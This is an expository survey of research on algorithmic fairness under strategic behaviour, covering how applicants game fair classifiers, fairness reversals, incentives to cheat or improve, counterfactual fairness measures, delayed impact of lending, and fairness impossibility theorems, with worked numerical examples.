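The 2021 experiments used three datasets, covering criminal defendants and whether they reoffended (COMPAS), law students and whether they passed the bar exam, and communities and their crime rates. Estornell and colleagues first built classifiers from one feature at a time, using four features from each dataset and three measures of fairness. The fair threshold was higher than the ordinary one in 30 of the 36 combinations. In the other six, the condition for raising the threshold failed, the fair classifier accepted everyone, or there was hardly any gap to begin with.

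They then used many features together, with three kinds of ordinary classifier (logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks) and two fair-learning algorithms, Reductions and GerryFair. Reversal was common on the law school and crime data, but they describe it as "quite infrequent" on COMPAS in the main text and report no cases there in the supplement. They suspect this is because group and outcome are less closely linked in COMPAS, so the people who gain from gaming are more representative of the whole population.

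In all of these experiments, a program calculated how applicants would manipulate their features. The results therefore show what could happen if people responded optimally, but not how often real people do. The crime data fit this setup especially poorly, because each "applicant" is an entire community, described by features such as its average rent.

The 2023 study used five datasets, dropping COMPAS and adding data on income, credit and school grades. Reversals were again common, though not universal. Three examples with two features each show that how a classifier becomes fair matters. The table gives acceptance rates before any gaming.

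| Dataset and groups | Ordinary classifier | Fair classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Income: men / women | 63% / 45% | 42% / 39% |
| Crime: white / non-white | 84% / 26% | 62% / 23% |
| Law school: white / non-white | 64% / 35% | 62% / 51% |

On the income and crime data, the fair classifier narrowed the gap mostly by rejecting more of the advantaged group, the adjustment that leads to reversals. On the law school data, it mostly accepted more non-white students, and it stayed fairer than the ordinary classifier over a broad range of budgets. Before any gaming occurs, a lender could check whether its constraint raised one group's acceptance rate or lowered the other's.

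The 2021 analysis assumes that nobody can lie about their group. The later study also tested classifiers that use group membership in their decisions, and it let applicants misreport their group if their manipulation budget was large enough. The reversals were even more pronounced in these tests, and in one set fairness changed abruptly at exactly the budget that made misreporting possible.

### Whether to publish the constraint

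Applicants can exploit a lender's fair rule more precisely if they know which constraint it satisfies. But *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that fewer qualified people are accepted if the lender hides the constraint. The paper proposes that the lender publish a list of possible constraints without revealing which one it uses. Applicants then guess which one it is, apply, and update their beliefs after each decision. On three real datasets and one synthetic one, this partial disclosure produced a smaller gap in acceptance rates than full disclosure.

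This advantage may be temporary. Lv and colleagues also prove that applicants eventually work out the true constraint, and then know as much as they would under full disclosure. In one of their tests, the gap rose from 0.170 after five rounds to 0.188 after 40. Few people apply for the same loan 40 times, but applicants could learn from one another's results.

### Fairness constraints as incentives to cheat

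A fairness constraint can also change how many people find cheating worthwhile. *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) models cheating that has a fixed price and an uncertain result, such as paying someone else to take an exam. In the model, only unqualified people cheat, a cheater's score is a random draw from the scores of qualified people, and the institution can set a different threshold for each group.

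People cheat if the increase in their chance of passing outweighs the drawbacks of cheating. When the threshold is very low, they would probably pass without cheating, and when it is very high, even a qualified stand-in would probably fail. Cheating is therefore most common at a threshold in between. A fairness constraint encourages cheating in a group if it moves that group's threshold closer to this point, and discourages it if it moves the threshold far enough away.

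For example, suppose that in both groups qualified people's scores have density 2x and unqualified people's scores have density 2(1 − x). The gain from cheating is then 2θ(1 − θ), the same formula as for the acceptance gap above. If the price of cheating is spread evenly across people between 0 and the full value of acceptance, this is also the share of unqualified people who cheat. Suppose also that 80 percent of A and 30 percent of B are qualified, and that the lender ignores cheating and considers both kinds of error equally bad. It then sets thresholds of 0.2 for A and 0.7 for B, so 32 percent of A's unqualified members and 42 percent of B's cheat.

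Equal opportunity would require a single threshold here, because qualified people in the two groups have the same scores. If the groups are the same size, the best common threshold is 0.45, and the share of unqualified people who cheat rises to 49.5 percent in both. If A makes up 90 percent of applicants, the best common threshold is 0.25, and the share who cheat rises to 37.5 percent in A and falls to the same level in B.

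Zhang and colleagues proved that even when the lender anticipates cheating, a fairness constraint can encourage one group to cheat and discourage the other, or discourage both. In their simulations with US credit scores, constraints usually had opposite effects on the two groups. When cheating was very expensive, however, demographic parity encouraged it among both Black and Hispanic borrowers. The researchers had no data on what cheating costs, so they tried a range of assumed costs.

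A lender that ignores cheating can profit from a fairness constraint. In one simulation, equal opportunity raised the lender's payoff from 0.396 to 0.397 for white borrowers and from 0.181 to 0.201 for Asian borrowers. This would be impossible without cheating, because the unconstrained thresholds would already be the most profitable. The constraint happened to move both thresholds to levels where fewer people cheated.

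Lowering the disadvantaged group's threshold can prevent a fairness reversal, but if people can truly improve, it may also discourage them from doing so. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), applicants choose between manipulation and improvement, which takes more effort but raises their scores further. When a fairness constraint lowers a group's threshold, manipulation is more often enough to pass, so fewer people have a reason to improve. In simulations with credit score data where the lender ignored applicants' responses, both demographic parity and equal opportunity left fewer Black borrowers qualified than no constraint did. This happened even though manipulation and improvement each took the same effort and worked equally well in both groups.

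The size of this effect is doubtful. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite evidence that improvement adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score, but their simulation adds 0.45 to 0.85 to scores that run from 0 to 1. On the usual scale from 300 to 850, 85 points is only about 0.15 of the range.

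## Classifiers designed in advance for strategic applicants

Fairness reversal happens because the lender imposes its fairness constraint on features that applicants later change. An obvious repair is to impose the constraint on the features that people will have after they respond:

minimize over f: Pr[ f(Δ_g(x)) ≠ y ]

subject to: the group gap of f, measured on Δ_g(x), is at most ε

Here Δ_g(x) is the best response of a person in group g whose original features are x. Lv and colleagues state the problem in this general form. If the lender solves it and is right about how people respond, the gap stays within ε after applicants game the classifier.

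### Why this is harder than the static problem

In the static problem, the lender has one fixed table of features and can test any number of rules on it. In the strategic problem, each rule f produces its own table, because applicants' best responses depend on f. The lender can't observe those tables before deploying the rules, so it has to calculate them from an assumed cost function for each group.

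Static methods often let the lender pick at random among several rules. The error rate of the mixture is then the average of the separate error rates, which makes the optimization easier. Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, point out that this no longer works if applicants have to respond before the lender picks.

In the earlier uniform example, people at 0.6 or above are qualified, and group A can add 0.2 to a score but group B only 0.05. Suppose the lender tosses a coin between thresholds of 0.65 and 0.8. B's error rates under the two are 0 and 15 percent, which average 7.5 percent. But if applicants must act before the toss and every point is equally hard to gain, they will raise their scores only half as far for half a chance of acceptance, and B's error rate is 10 percent. Diana and colleagues therefore have the lender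 toss the coin and publish the result before applicants act, so that the error rate is again the average of the rates under the two thresholds.

### Protecting the group with the most errors

Diana and colleagues use minimax group fairness, which means choosing the rule that makes the highest group error rate as low as possible. In the uniform example, thresholds from 0.65 to 0.8 produce equally many errors overall. The minimax threshold is 0.725, where each group's error rate is 7.5 percent.

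However, the rule still errs in A only by passing unqualified people and in B only by failing qualified people. The true positive rate is 100 percent in A and about 81 percent in B, so the rule would violate a guarantee of equal opportunity by about 19 percentage points. Diana and colleagues leave criteria that separate the two kinds of error to future work.

Their first algorithm, like that of Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, requires separable costs. Each group can have its own cost function, though the functions can differ only within limits. The best rule then sets one cutoff for each group's cost function, and an applicant must clear all of them. With n people in the data and G groups, the algorithm tries (n + 1)^G combinations of cutoffs. For 1,000 people, that is about a million combinations with two groups and a trillion with four.

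For other costs, the lender can use a second algorithm. In each round, it finds the rule with the lowest weighted error and then gives more weight to the groups with the most errors. At the end, it picks one of these rules at random. Getting within γ of the best result for G groups takes 8 ln(G) / γ² rounds, or about 14,000 for two groups and a γ of 2 percentage points. If the lender also wants the lowest overall error among the minimax-fair rules, it needs a third algorithm, which takes about 16 trillion rounds at the same tolerance. Each round requires an exact solution to an ordinary strategic classification problem, which can be NP-hard.

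With an approximate solver, the second algorithm converged within 3,000 rounds on all four datasets in the study. When everyone had the same budget for manipulation, a minimax rule that ignored manipulation did about 20 percent worse than the rules that accounted for it on three datasets, and about 50 percent worse on the fourth.

### Equalizing what people pay

Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, prove that a rule with equal acceptance rates can still impose higher manipulation costs on the disadvantaged group if the groups differ in costs or features. In the uniform example, a threshold of 0.6 accepts 40 percent of both groups before anyone reacts. The average rejected person is 0.3 below the threshold, and closing that distance would cost 1.5 times the value of acceptance in A and 6 times in B. Even if each point cost everyone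 the same, rejected people in one group could be further below the threshold, because equal acceptance rates fix only the share of each group that falls below it.

Keswani and Celis want every group to have the same opportunity to manipulate a classifier, because manipulation sometimes corrects the classifier's mistakes. For example, moderation software on social media sometimes suppresses inoffensive posts by Black activists, who get around it by changing words or posting screenshots. Keswani and Celis derive limits on the difference in manipulation costs between groups from quantities such as acceptance rates and the steepness of the cost function, and add these limits to the lender's optimization as constraints. On credit score and census income data, this lowered the minority group's manipulation costs.

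One cost measure they consider is the average amount that a group's members spend, counting people who give up as spending nothing. At a threshold of 0.8 in the uniform example, A's members spend 0.1 on average and B's only 0.025, although B's qualified members would need to spend four times as much as A's to pass. A lender could therefore do well on this measure by making it too costly for anyone in B to pass.

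### Random thresholds and similar people

Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, whatever their group. Formally, the difference between two people's chances of acceptance must be at most a constant M times the distance between their features. Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* that no fixed threshold on a score can meet this requirement if differences in features show up in the score.

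Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and everyone can add up to 0.2 to their score. Someone who starts at 0.6 passes, while someone who starts at 0.599 gives up and fails. They could start even closer together and still get opposite outcomes, so no M is large enough. The first person's cost equals the full value of acceptance, while the second person's is zero. Without gaming, outcomes would still jump, at 0.8 instead of 0.6, but costs would not.

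Drawing the threshold at random smooths out both jumps. Two people get different outcomes only if the threshold lands where one of them can reach it and the other can't. If the probability density of the threshold never exceeds L, the chance of this is at most L times the difference between their scores. For instance, the lender could draw the threshold uniformly between 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a density of 5. People whose scores differ by 0.01 then have chances of approval that differ by at most 5 percentage points. However, the random threshold has an error rate of 5 percent, while the fixed threshold made no errors.

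To find the best distribution, Zuo and Khalili divide the range of thresholds into bins and calculate the error rate in each. The lender then chooses a density for each bin, no higher than L, that minimizes the average error. This is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. Without further constraints, the solution assigns density L to the bins with the lowest error rates until the total probability reaches one. A limit on the group gap adds only another linear constraint, if the lender may use different thresholds for different groups.

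They tested this on credit scores and on law students' bar exam results. The table compares the fixed threshold with the most heavily randomized one. The unfairness ratio is the largest difference in outcome per unit of distance between two people. The F1 score measures accuracy and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Data | Unfairness ratio, fixed / random | F1 score, fixed / random |
|---|---|---|
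| Credit scores | 4.42 / 0.10 | 0.986 / 0.975 |
| Law school | 3.16 / 0.18 | 0.680 / 0.545 |

Individual fairness therefore required little sacrifice on one dataset but a lot on the other. It also didn't ensure group fairness. With a milder limit on the density, the racial gap in true positive rates on the law school data grew from 35 to 43 percentage points.

The guarantee holds only before the draw. Once the lender has drawn and published a threshold of 0.8, the people at 0.599 and 0.6 are back in their original position. If it draws a new threshold for each application, the same person can fail one day and pass the next. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) notes that a randomized classifier that is right 99 percent of the time on every case will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts. The paper also shows that picking from a finite list of rules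 can't eliminate the jumps. With 100 rules, at least 1 percentage point of unfairness remains between some nearly identical people.

Wu and colleagues add that individually fair randomized rules protect against manipulation, since a small change in features raises the chance of acceptance only slightly. This protection requires applicants to act before the random draw. In Zuo and Khalili's model, applicants respond to the threshold the lender has already drawn, so they know exactly how much they need to change their features.

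### Applicants who copy one another

If a lender promises individual fairness, meaning that similar people get similar decisions, an applicant can find somebody the lender has accepted and copy that person's profile. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) model this imitation in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*. An applicant's best response then depends on which accepted people they can see, as well as on the decision rule and their own features. The method simulates the copying during training and penalizes the classifier for treating similar people differently. Because the lender can't be sure who sees whom, the simulation replaces 20 percent of the visible peers at random.

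Imitation alone made decisions look more consistent. On synthetic payment data, an ordinary strategic classifier gave different decisions to 14.8 percent of pairs of similar applicants when applicants responded independently, and to 10.2 percent when they imitated. The rate fell because applicants moved towards profiles that the classifier accepted, whether or not they were qualified. Training the classifier to account for imitation reduced the rate under imitation to 5.1 percent.

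The study also reports that imitators beat the classifier more often than independent applicants did. This can't be true of people with the same knowledge, costs and options, because an independent applicant could choose any profile that an imitator copies, so the simulations presumably gave the two groups different limits. Imitation makes more sense as a model of people who don't know the rule.

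### Applicants who know part of the fairness rule

People's knowledge also shapes their response under Lv and colleagues' partial fairness awareness, in which the lender reveals only a list of possible constraints. An applicant might start by giving each of four constraints a probability of 25 percent. As the applicant sees more decisions, the probability they assign to each wrong constraint eventually shrinks exponentially.

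As applicants learned, the measure of how many qualified people the lender accepted rose from 0.545 after five rounds to 0.573 after 40, but the gap in acceptance rates between groups also rose. With the fastest learning tested, the measure reached 0.597 and the gap 0.196. More learning therefore helped qualified applicants but hurt group fairness. A lender can't fully choose between the two because it doesn't control how fast people learn.

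Their proof that hiding the constraint reduces acceptances has a gap. It assumes that the fair rule sets a high threshold for A and a low one for B, and that applicants who don't know this aim for a threshold in between. Applicants in A therefore aim too low and are rejected. But the proof also counts lost acceptances in B, where applicants aim higher than necessary and so would waste effort but still be accepted.

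### When a fair rule encourages improvement

A lender would rather have applicants improve than manipulate. In the model by Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, both actions raise a score by an uncertain amount. Suppose acceptance is worth 1. Manipulation costs 0.2 and adds between 0 and 0.2 to the score, improvement costs 0.3 and adds between 0.2 and 0.4, and all amounts within each range are equally likely. People less than 0.02 below the threshold then manipulate, because manipulation costs less and will probably be enough to get them accepted. People between 0.02 and 0.34 below it improve, and those further down do nothing.

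If improvement is somewhat harder relative to what it adds, people far from the threshold may take a chance on manipulation while those closer to it improve. If it is much harder, everyone who acts manipulates, and the lender can't change this by moving the threshold. A rule can therefore steer people towards improvement only if improvement isn't too hard relative to what it adds, and it works best if many unqualified people are in the range where improving is worthwhile.

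Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove, under several conditions on how scores are distributed, that a lender that anticipates applicants' strategic responses sets a higher threshold than one that ignores them. With the higher threshold, fewer unqualified people get loans by manipulating and, if improvement is easy enough, more people get loans by improving. It also means that a larger number of qualified people have to manipulate to get a loan.

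Lowering B's threshold to meet a fairness constraint can discourage B's members from improving, as the earlier simulations showed. Within the range the result covers, raising A's threshold encourages A's members to improve, and both effects occur whether or not the lender anticipates applicants' responses. But a lender that anticipates these responses starts from higher thresholds, so B's can remain high enough to make improvement worthwhile. In simulations with credit score data, such a lender met the same fairness criteria while preserving or strengthening the incentive to improve. The doubts about how many points improvement adds in these simulations apply here too.

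### When the assumed costs are wrong

Each of these results depends on knowledge that a lender may not have.

| Result | What it makes fair | What the lender must know |
|---|---|---|
| Diana and colleagues | The worst group's error rate | Every group's cost function |
| Keswani and Celis | Manipulation costs, along with acceptance rates | Every group's cost function, or how steep it can be |
| Zuo and Khalili | Similar people's chances or costs | A score that ranks people correctly and alone determines their costs |
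| Lv and colleagues, partial awareness | The group gap | What applicants believe and how fast they learn |
| Lv and colleagues, imitation | Similar people's decisions | Costs, and whom applicants can see and copy |
| Alhanouti and Naghizadeh | Acceptance rates or true positive rates | Costs and likely gains of both actions, by group |

A small error in the lender's estimate of applicants' costs can invalidate a certificate. In the uniform example, a threshold of 0.65 gives both groups a true positive rate of 100 percent after gaming. If B's costs are 25 percent higher than the lender assumed, its members can add only 0.04 instead of 0.05. Those who start between 0.6 and 0.61 then fail, and the gap in true positive rates is 2.5 points, over the 2-point limit.

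Diana and colleagues compared their method, which used each group's true budget, with a shortcut that adjusted a finished classifier for the average budget. When all groups had the same budget, the shortcut did about as well on three of the four datasets. When minority groups had larger budgets than the majority, the shortcut did 2.17 times worse on heart failure data, 1.42 times worse on credit data and 1.17 times worse on criminal justice data, at the largest budgets tested. The average mostly reflects the large groups' budgets, so the correction was least accurate for the small groups. The heart failure figure is the least reliable because that dataset has only 299 patients.

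A lender can also misjudge the kind of response applicants will make. In the imitation study, classifiers trained on the assumption that applicants act independently typically lost 2 to 4 percent of their accuracy when applicants copied their peers instead. On the synthetic data, such a classifier was right 75.9 percent of the time, compared with 86.1 percent for one trained for imitation. Randomly changing the visible peers during training made accuracy more stable when the lender was wrong about which peers applicants could see, but it hardly affected individual fairness.

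In all of these experiments, a program generated the responses, so the researchers chose the true costs. Diana and colleagues also assume, as is common in this field, that the data record people's features before any manipulation. But a lender's records come from people who were already responding to its previous rule. Suppose everyone can add 0.2 and the old threshold was 0.8, so that every qualified applicant has a recorded score of at least 0.8. A lender that mistakes these for original scores and allows for another 0.2 could raise its threshold to 1, which would reject half of the qualified applicants.

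## Decisions that change the outcome being predicted

A hospital predicts which patients will deteriorate so that it can treat them in time. When the treatment works, the patient recovers, and the prediction looks wrong in the records. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that this effect alone can make a predictor fail a fairness test it passed in training, even if nobody games the features and the patients are the same people the hospital trained on.

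### How a treatment makes a fair predictor look unfair

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, and 60 percent of each group will deteriorate without treatment. In both groups, the hospital's predictor flags 80 percent of those patients and 20 percent of the others, so equalized odds holds. The label now marks a bad outcome, so a true positive is a flagged patient who deteriorates.

The predictions persuade the hospital to start a treatment that halves each patient's risk. It reaches 90 percent of group A but only 50 percent of group B, perhaps because B lives farther from the clinic. Assume for now that flagged and unflagged patients are equally likely to get it. The share of a group that deteriorates is then

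(share untreated × risk without treatment) + (share treated × risk with treatment)

This gives 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 33 percent in A, and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 45 percent in B. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate.

| | Both groups, no treatment | A, with treatment | B, with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorate | 60% | 33% | 45% |
| Flagged | 56% | 56% | 56% |
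| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| Precision | 86% | 47% | 64% |

An auditor would now find a gap of 8 percentage points in false positive rates and 17 in precision, although every patient has the same features and flag as before. The predictor looks worse for A, the group that got more help. Of the 296 apparent false alarms in A, 216 are patients who would have deteriorated without treatment.

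The true positive rate can also change. If the hospital treats only flagged patients and reaches 90 percent of them in A and 50 percent in B, the rate falls to 69 percent in A and 75 percent in B. Demographic parity is unaffected in both versions because it doesn't depend on outcomes. Mishler and Dalmasso prove that this holds in general, as long as the population stays the same.

They also simulated lenders whose loans help people buy homes. Each simulated loan multiplied the odds of buying one by ten, which raised a low-income applicant's chance from 30 to 81 percent. One predictor, based on income, started out equally reliable for both groups. Loan officers then approved more people in the poorer group who were predicted not to buy a home. Many of them did buy one, so the predictor became less reliable for that group. The gap in reliability between the groups grew with the number of people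 the officers helped.

A second predictor relied on pure noise. When officers approved more of the people it favored in one group, the loans made its predictions come true, so it became more accurate for that group. Its error rates, which had been equal across groups, then differed.

### Measuring fairness on what would have happened

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend fairness measures that use counterfactual outcomes. Let Y⁰ be a patient's outcome without treatment, whether or not the patient was in fact treated. Counterfactual equalized odds requires

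Pr(flag | Y⁰ = 1, group A) = Pr(flag | Y⁰ = 1, group B)

and the same for Y⁰ = 0. In the hospital example, these rates are 80 and 20 percent in both groups, before and after the treatment starts.

The proof that such a guarantee survives deployment assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment, and that the population stays the same, including how people would respond to treatment. The second condition keeps most of the static assumption, because it lets the hospital change its decisions but rules out new kinds of patients and people who change their features to influence the predictor.

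The hospital also has to estimate Y⁰, since it never sees what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) discusses the conditions for making this estimate at US child welfare hotlines, where staff decide which reports to investigate. Investigating one family must not affect another family's outcome. Every case must have some chance of not being investigated. The records must also contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which no one can confirm from data.

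The last assumption matters most when a treatment reaches almost everyone. In the hospital example, only 10 percent of group A went untreated. If those patients were chosen at random, about 60 percent of them deteriorated, and the hospital can infer the right risk for the whole group. But suppose doctors didn't treat the patients who looked healthiest to them and didn't record that impression. Perhaps only 40 percent of the untreated patients would then deteriorate, and the hospital would underestimate A's risk by 20 points.

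Coston and colleagues use a "doubly robust" method, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of who gets treated and works if either model is correct. The method can't make up for information that nobody recorded. They also suggest leaving out cases that staff are nearly certain to investigate, but then a fairness guarantee wouldn't cover those cases, which are probably among the most serious.

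Ignoring the problem can be worse. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a school district that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. In the minority group, 40 percent of students would fail without a tutor, and 60 percent of those already get one. In the majority group, the figures are 20 percent and 40 percent. The district adopts a predictor that satisfies equalized odds on observed outcomes, flagging 80 percent of students who fail and 10 percent of students who succeed in each group.

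Students who passed because of a tutor appear in the data as successes, so the predictor mostly fails to flag similar students. If tutoring always works, the predictor flags only 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 38 percent of the minority students who need a tutor, compared with 52 percent in the majority. A district that assigned tutors by these flags would cut the share of these students who get tutors from 60 to 38 percent in the minority and raise it from 40 to 52 percent in the majority. Mishler and colleagues found that the minority's share falls whenever tutoring works for more than half of the students who would otherwise fail.

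Their repair randomly flips some of an existing predictor's outputs. A linear program chooses the flip probabilities, which depend on the person's group and the original output, so that the groups' counterfactual error rates differ by no more than a set tolerance. This constrains the predictor but not the people who use it, so decisions can still be unequal if staff also rely on other information that differs between the groups.

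### When a fair loan harms the borrower

A counterfactual measure can stay constant while people become worse off. In the earlier example, high interest rates pushed some of group B's good borrowers into default. The true positive rate stays at 90 percent even if it is based on who would have repaid at a lower interest rate, so the counterfactual measure doesn't reflect the harm either.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) directly measures the effect of loans on borrowers. A loan raises the borrower's credit score if they repay and lowers it if they default. The delayed impact on a group is the average change in its members' scores, counting people without a loan as unchanged.

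In the simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, so a borrower gains on average if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a chance of at least 80 percent to break even. Because the bank's threshold is higher, the loans it makes for profit do no harm on average, but it also turns down people with chances between 67 and 80 percent, who would have benefited.

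Suppose chances of repayment in the disadvantaged group are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Lending to more of its members would then have the following effect.

| Share of the group with loans | Lowest chance of repayment accepted | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | 80% | +10.5 |
| 33% | 67% | +12.5 |
| 47% | 53% | +10.5 |
| 67% | 33% | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | −12 |

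A fairness constraint that raises lending from 20 percent to anything below 47 percent helps the group more than profit-seeking does. Between 47 and 67 percent, the group gains less than it would have without the constraint. At 67 percent the average score stays the same, and beyond that it falls.

If the bank would lend to 20 percent of the disadvantaged group and 80 percent of the other, demographic parity requires a common rate between the two, which depends partly on the groups' sizes. The smaller the disadvantaged group, the closer this rate is to 80 percent, so harm from too many loans is most likely for small minorities. Equal opportunity can also cause harm by requiring too many loans, but in other cases it requires too few. When a group has a few excellent borrowers and many poor ones, the bank may already approve a larger share of its good borrowers than of the other group's, and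 equalizing these shares can reduce the group's loans. Liu and colleagues found settings in which demographic parity helps and equal opportunity harms, and others in which the reverse is true.

In a model using real US credit scores from 2003, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned. Equal opportunity raised it about as much as maximizing profit did. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank was so cautious that none of the rules lowered the average. The gains and penalties were assumptions, and the model covers only one round of lending, in which being refused a loan does no harm.

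Fairness constraints look better if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because it then lends the group too little and there is more room for extra loans to help. Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping the constraint and directly maximizing the group's average gain, while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. This requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers.

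Later work tries to learn these effects from data. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) defines its fairness guarantee in terms of delayed impact, and its method can be combined with static fairness constraints. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes other methods that learn a rule from historical data, estimate its delayed impact from the outcomes that follow, and use this estimate as a reward for choosing better rules.

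### Why unequal base rates force a choice

The treatment in the hospital example also made several kinds of fairness incompatible. The base rate is the share of a group with the outcome in question. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links it to the error rates and precision:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

Here p is the base rate, and FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. The formula follows from counting true and false positives among N people. There are p × N × TPR true positives. Multiplying that by (1 − precision) / precision gives the number of false positives, and dividing the result by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome gives the FPR.

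If a tool has the same precision and true positive rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for them must differ. Chouldechova studied COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose a tool has a precision of 70 percent and a true positive rate of 60 percent for both groups. Its false positive rate would then be 27 percent for Black defendants and 16 percent for white defendants. Better engineering could lower both rates, but under these conditions they would be equal only if the tool produced no false positives or no true positives.

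Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They require that scores be calibrated within each group, that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that people without it do too. All three conditions can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even if small violations are allowed, the data must be close to one of these two cases.

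Both hospital groups started with a base rate of 60 percent, so equal error rates and equal precision could coexist. The treatment moved the base rates to 33 and 45 percent, which made the two incompatible. Counterfactual measures make them compatible again because both groups have the same risk without treatment. These measures don't remove the conflict in the tutoring example, because 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other would fail without a tutor, and the theorem also applies to counterfactual base rates. Forecasts that stay calibrated while outcomes react wouldn't be enough either, since calibration is only one of the conflicting requirements.

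### Steering base rates together

The theorems treat base rates as fixed, but a decision rule that changes behavior can also change base rates. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) uses this to avoid the conflict. In its model, workers see an employer's hiring policy and decide how much to invest in their skills. This is improvement rather than manipulation, because more skilled workers are more productive. As older workers retire and new ones enter, the workforce settles into the skill distribution that the policy produces.

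The employer wants the two groups to end up equally productive, with equal hiring rates, error rates and predictive values. It can't achieve all of this with only one test score per worker and one hiring threshold per group. Equal error rates require the same threshold for both groups, but if one group starts with fewer skills or finds them harder to acquire, that threshold leaves it less productive. Giving that group a different threshold would change its incentive to train and make the error rates unequal.

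An employer that measures many skills can place more weight on those workers can improve, which gives the disadvantaged group a stronger reason to train. It can then adjust the weights on skills nobody can change to alter the error rates without affecting anyone's training. Somerstep and colleagues proved that, with enough skills of both kinds, many policies achieve all of these goals. The proof assumes normally distributed skills, quadratic training costs and only one kind of disadvantage, though a numerical example with both kinds also worked.

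These policies give the two groups equal rates by using different weights for each, so two workers with identical interviews can have different chances of being hired. The employer must also know in advance how each group will respond, and the guarantee doesn't cover the years before the workforce settles. In the numerical example, fairness violations were close to zero on the training data but somewhat larger on workers the algorithm hadn't seen.

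### Equal errors first, then different stakes

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, treat the groups' disadvantages as permanent and change the value of a decision. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a rule, such as reporting their income honestly. Complying has a private cost c. An agency sees a noisy score and makes a favorable or unfavorable decision, such as skipping or conducting an audit. The stakes, r, are the value of a favorable decision to the person.

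Someone who complies gets the favorable decision with probability TPR, and someone who doesn't gets it with probability FPR. A person therefore complies if

c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

The base rate is the share of the group whose costs are below this cutoff, so an agency can raise it by raising the stakes.

The first stage equalizes the error rates. Suppose the agency's score cutoff gives true and false positive rates of 80 and 20 percent in group A, but 70 and 30 percent in group B, whose scores are noisier. The agency can match B's rates in A by randomizing, which discards some of its information about A. It gives the favorable decision to five sixths of the people in A above the cutoff and one sixth of those below it. A's true positive rate becomes 5/6 × 80 + 1/6 × 20 = 70 percent, and its false positive rate becomes 5/6 × 20 + 1/6 × 80 = 30 percent.

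The second stage equalizes base rates. In Penn and Patty's first example, compliance costs are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 in A and 1 in B. With nothing at stake, 50 percent of A and 16 percent of B would comply, because compliance has no net cost for them. With the error rates above, different stakes have the following effects.

| Stakes, A / B | Compliance, A / B | Precision, A / B |
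|---|---|---|
| 2.5 / 2.5 | 84% / 50% | 93% / 70% |
| 0 / 2.5 | 50% / 50% | 70% / 70% |
| 2.5 / 5 | 84% / 84% | 93% / 93% |

The second row follows the construction in the proof, where the decision is worthless to people in A. In the third row, both groups have a reason to comply, but a favorable decision is worth twice as much to someone in B as to someone in A.

Penn and Patty therefore add two criteria to equal error rates and equal precision. Equal stakes requires the same decision to have the same value in both groups. Aligned incentives requires that classification never reduce compliance below what it would be with nothing at stake. They prove that an agency can always satisfy all the criteria except equal stakes. All four can hold together if and only if some cutoff of zero or more would make the same share of both groups comply.

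This can't happen in the first example, where B has fewer people than A below every cost level. It can happen if A's costs have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. A then has more people with very high compliance costs, and at a cutoff of 2, 84 percent of each group complies. Setting the stakes at 5 for everybody produces this cutoff, and all four criteria hold.

The crossing can also be at a negative cutoff. If costs average −1 in A with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 in B with a standard deviation of 2, the two groups comply at the same rate only at a cutoff of −2. To reach that cutoff with equal stakes, the agency would have to penalize people for getting the favorable decision. Compliance would fall from 84 percent in A and 50 percent in B to 16 percent in both.

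### What survives, and what becomes unequal

The two stages differ in how much they depend on the agency's knowledge. The error rates depend only on the decision rule and on how scores relate to behavior, so they stay equal even if the agency is wrong about costs or the base rates change, though not if people learn to fake their scores. Equal precision can fail if the agency is wrong about costs. In the case where all four criteria hold, suppose B's average cost is 1.25 instead of 1. Only 77 percent of B then comply, and precision is nearly 4 points lower in B than in A. Penn and Patty show that there is still a crossing nearby after a small change in costs, but the agency has to find it and reset the stakes.

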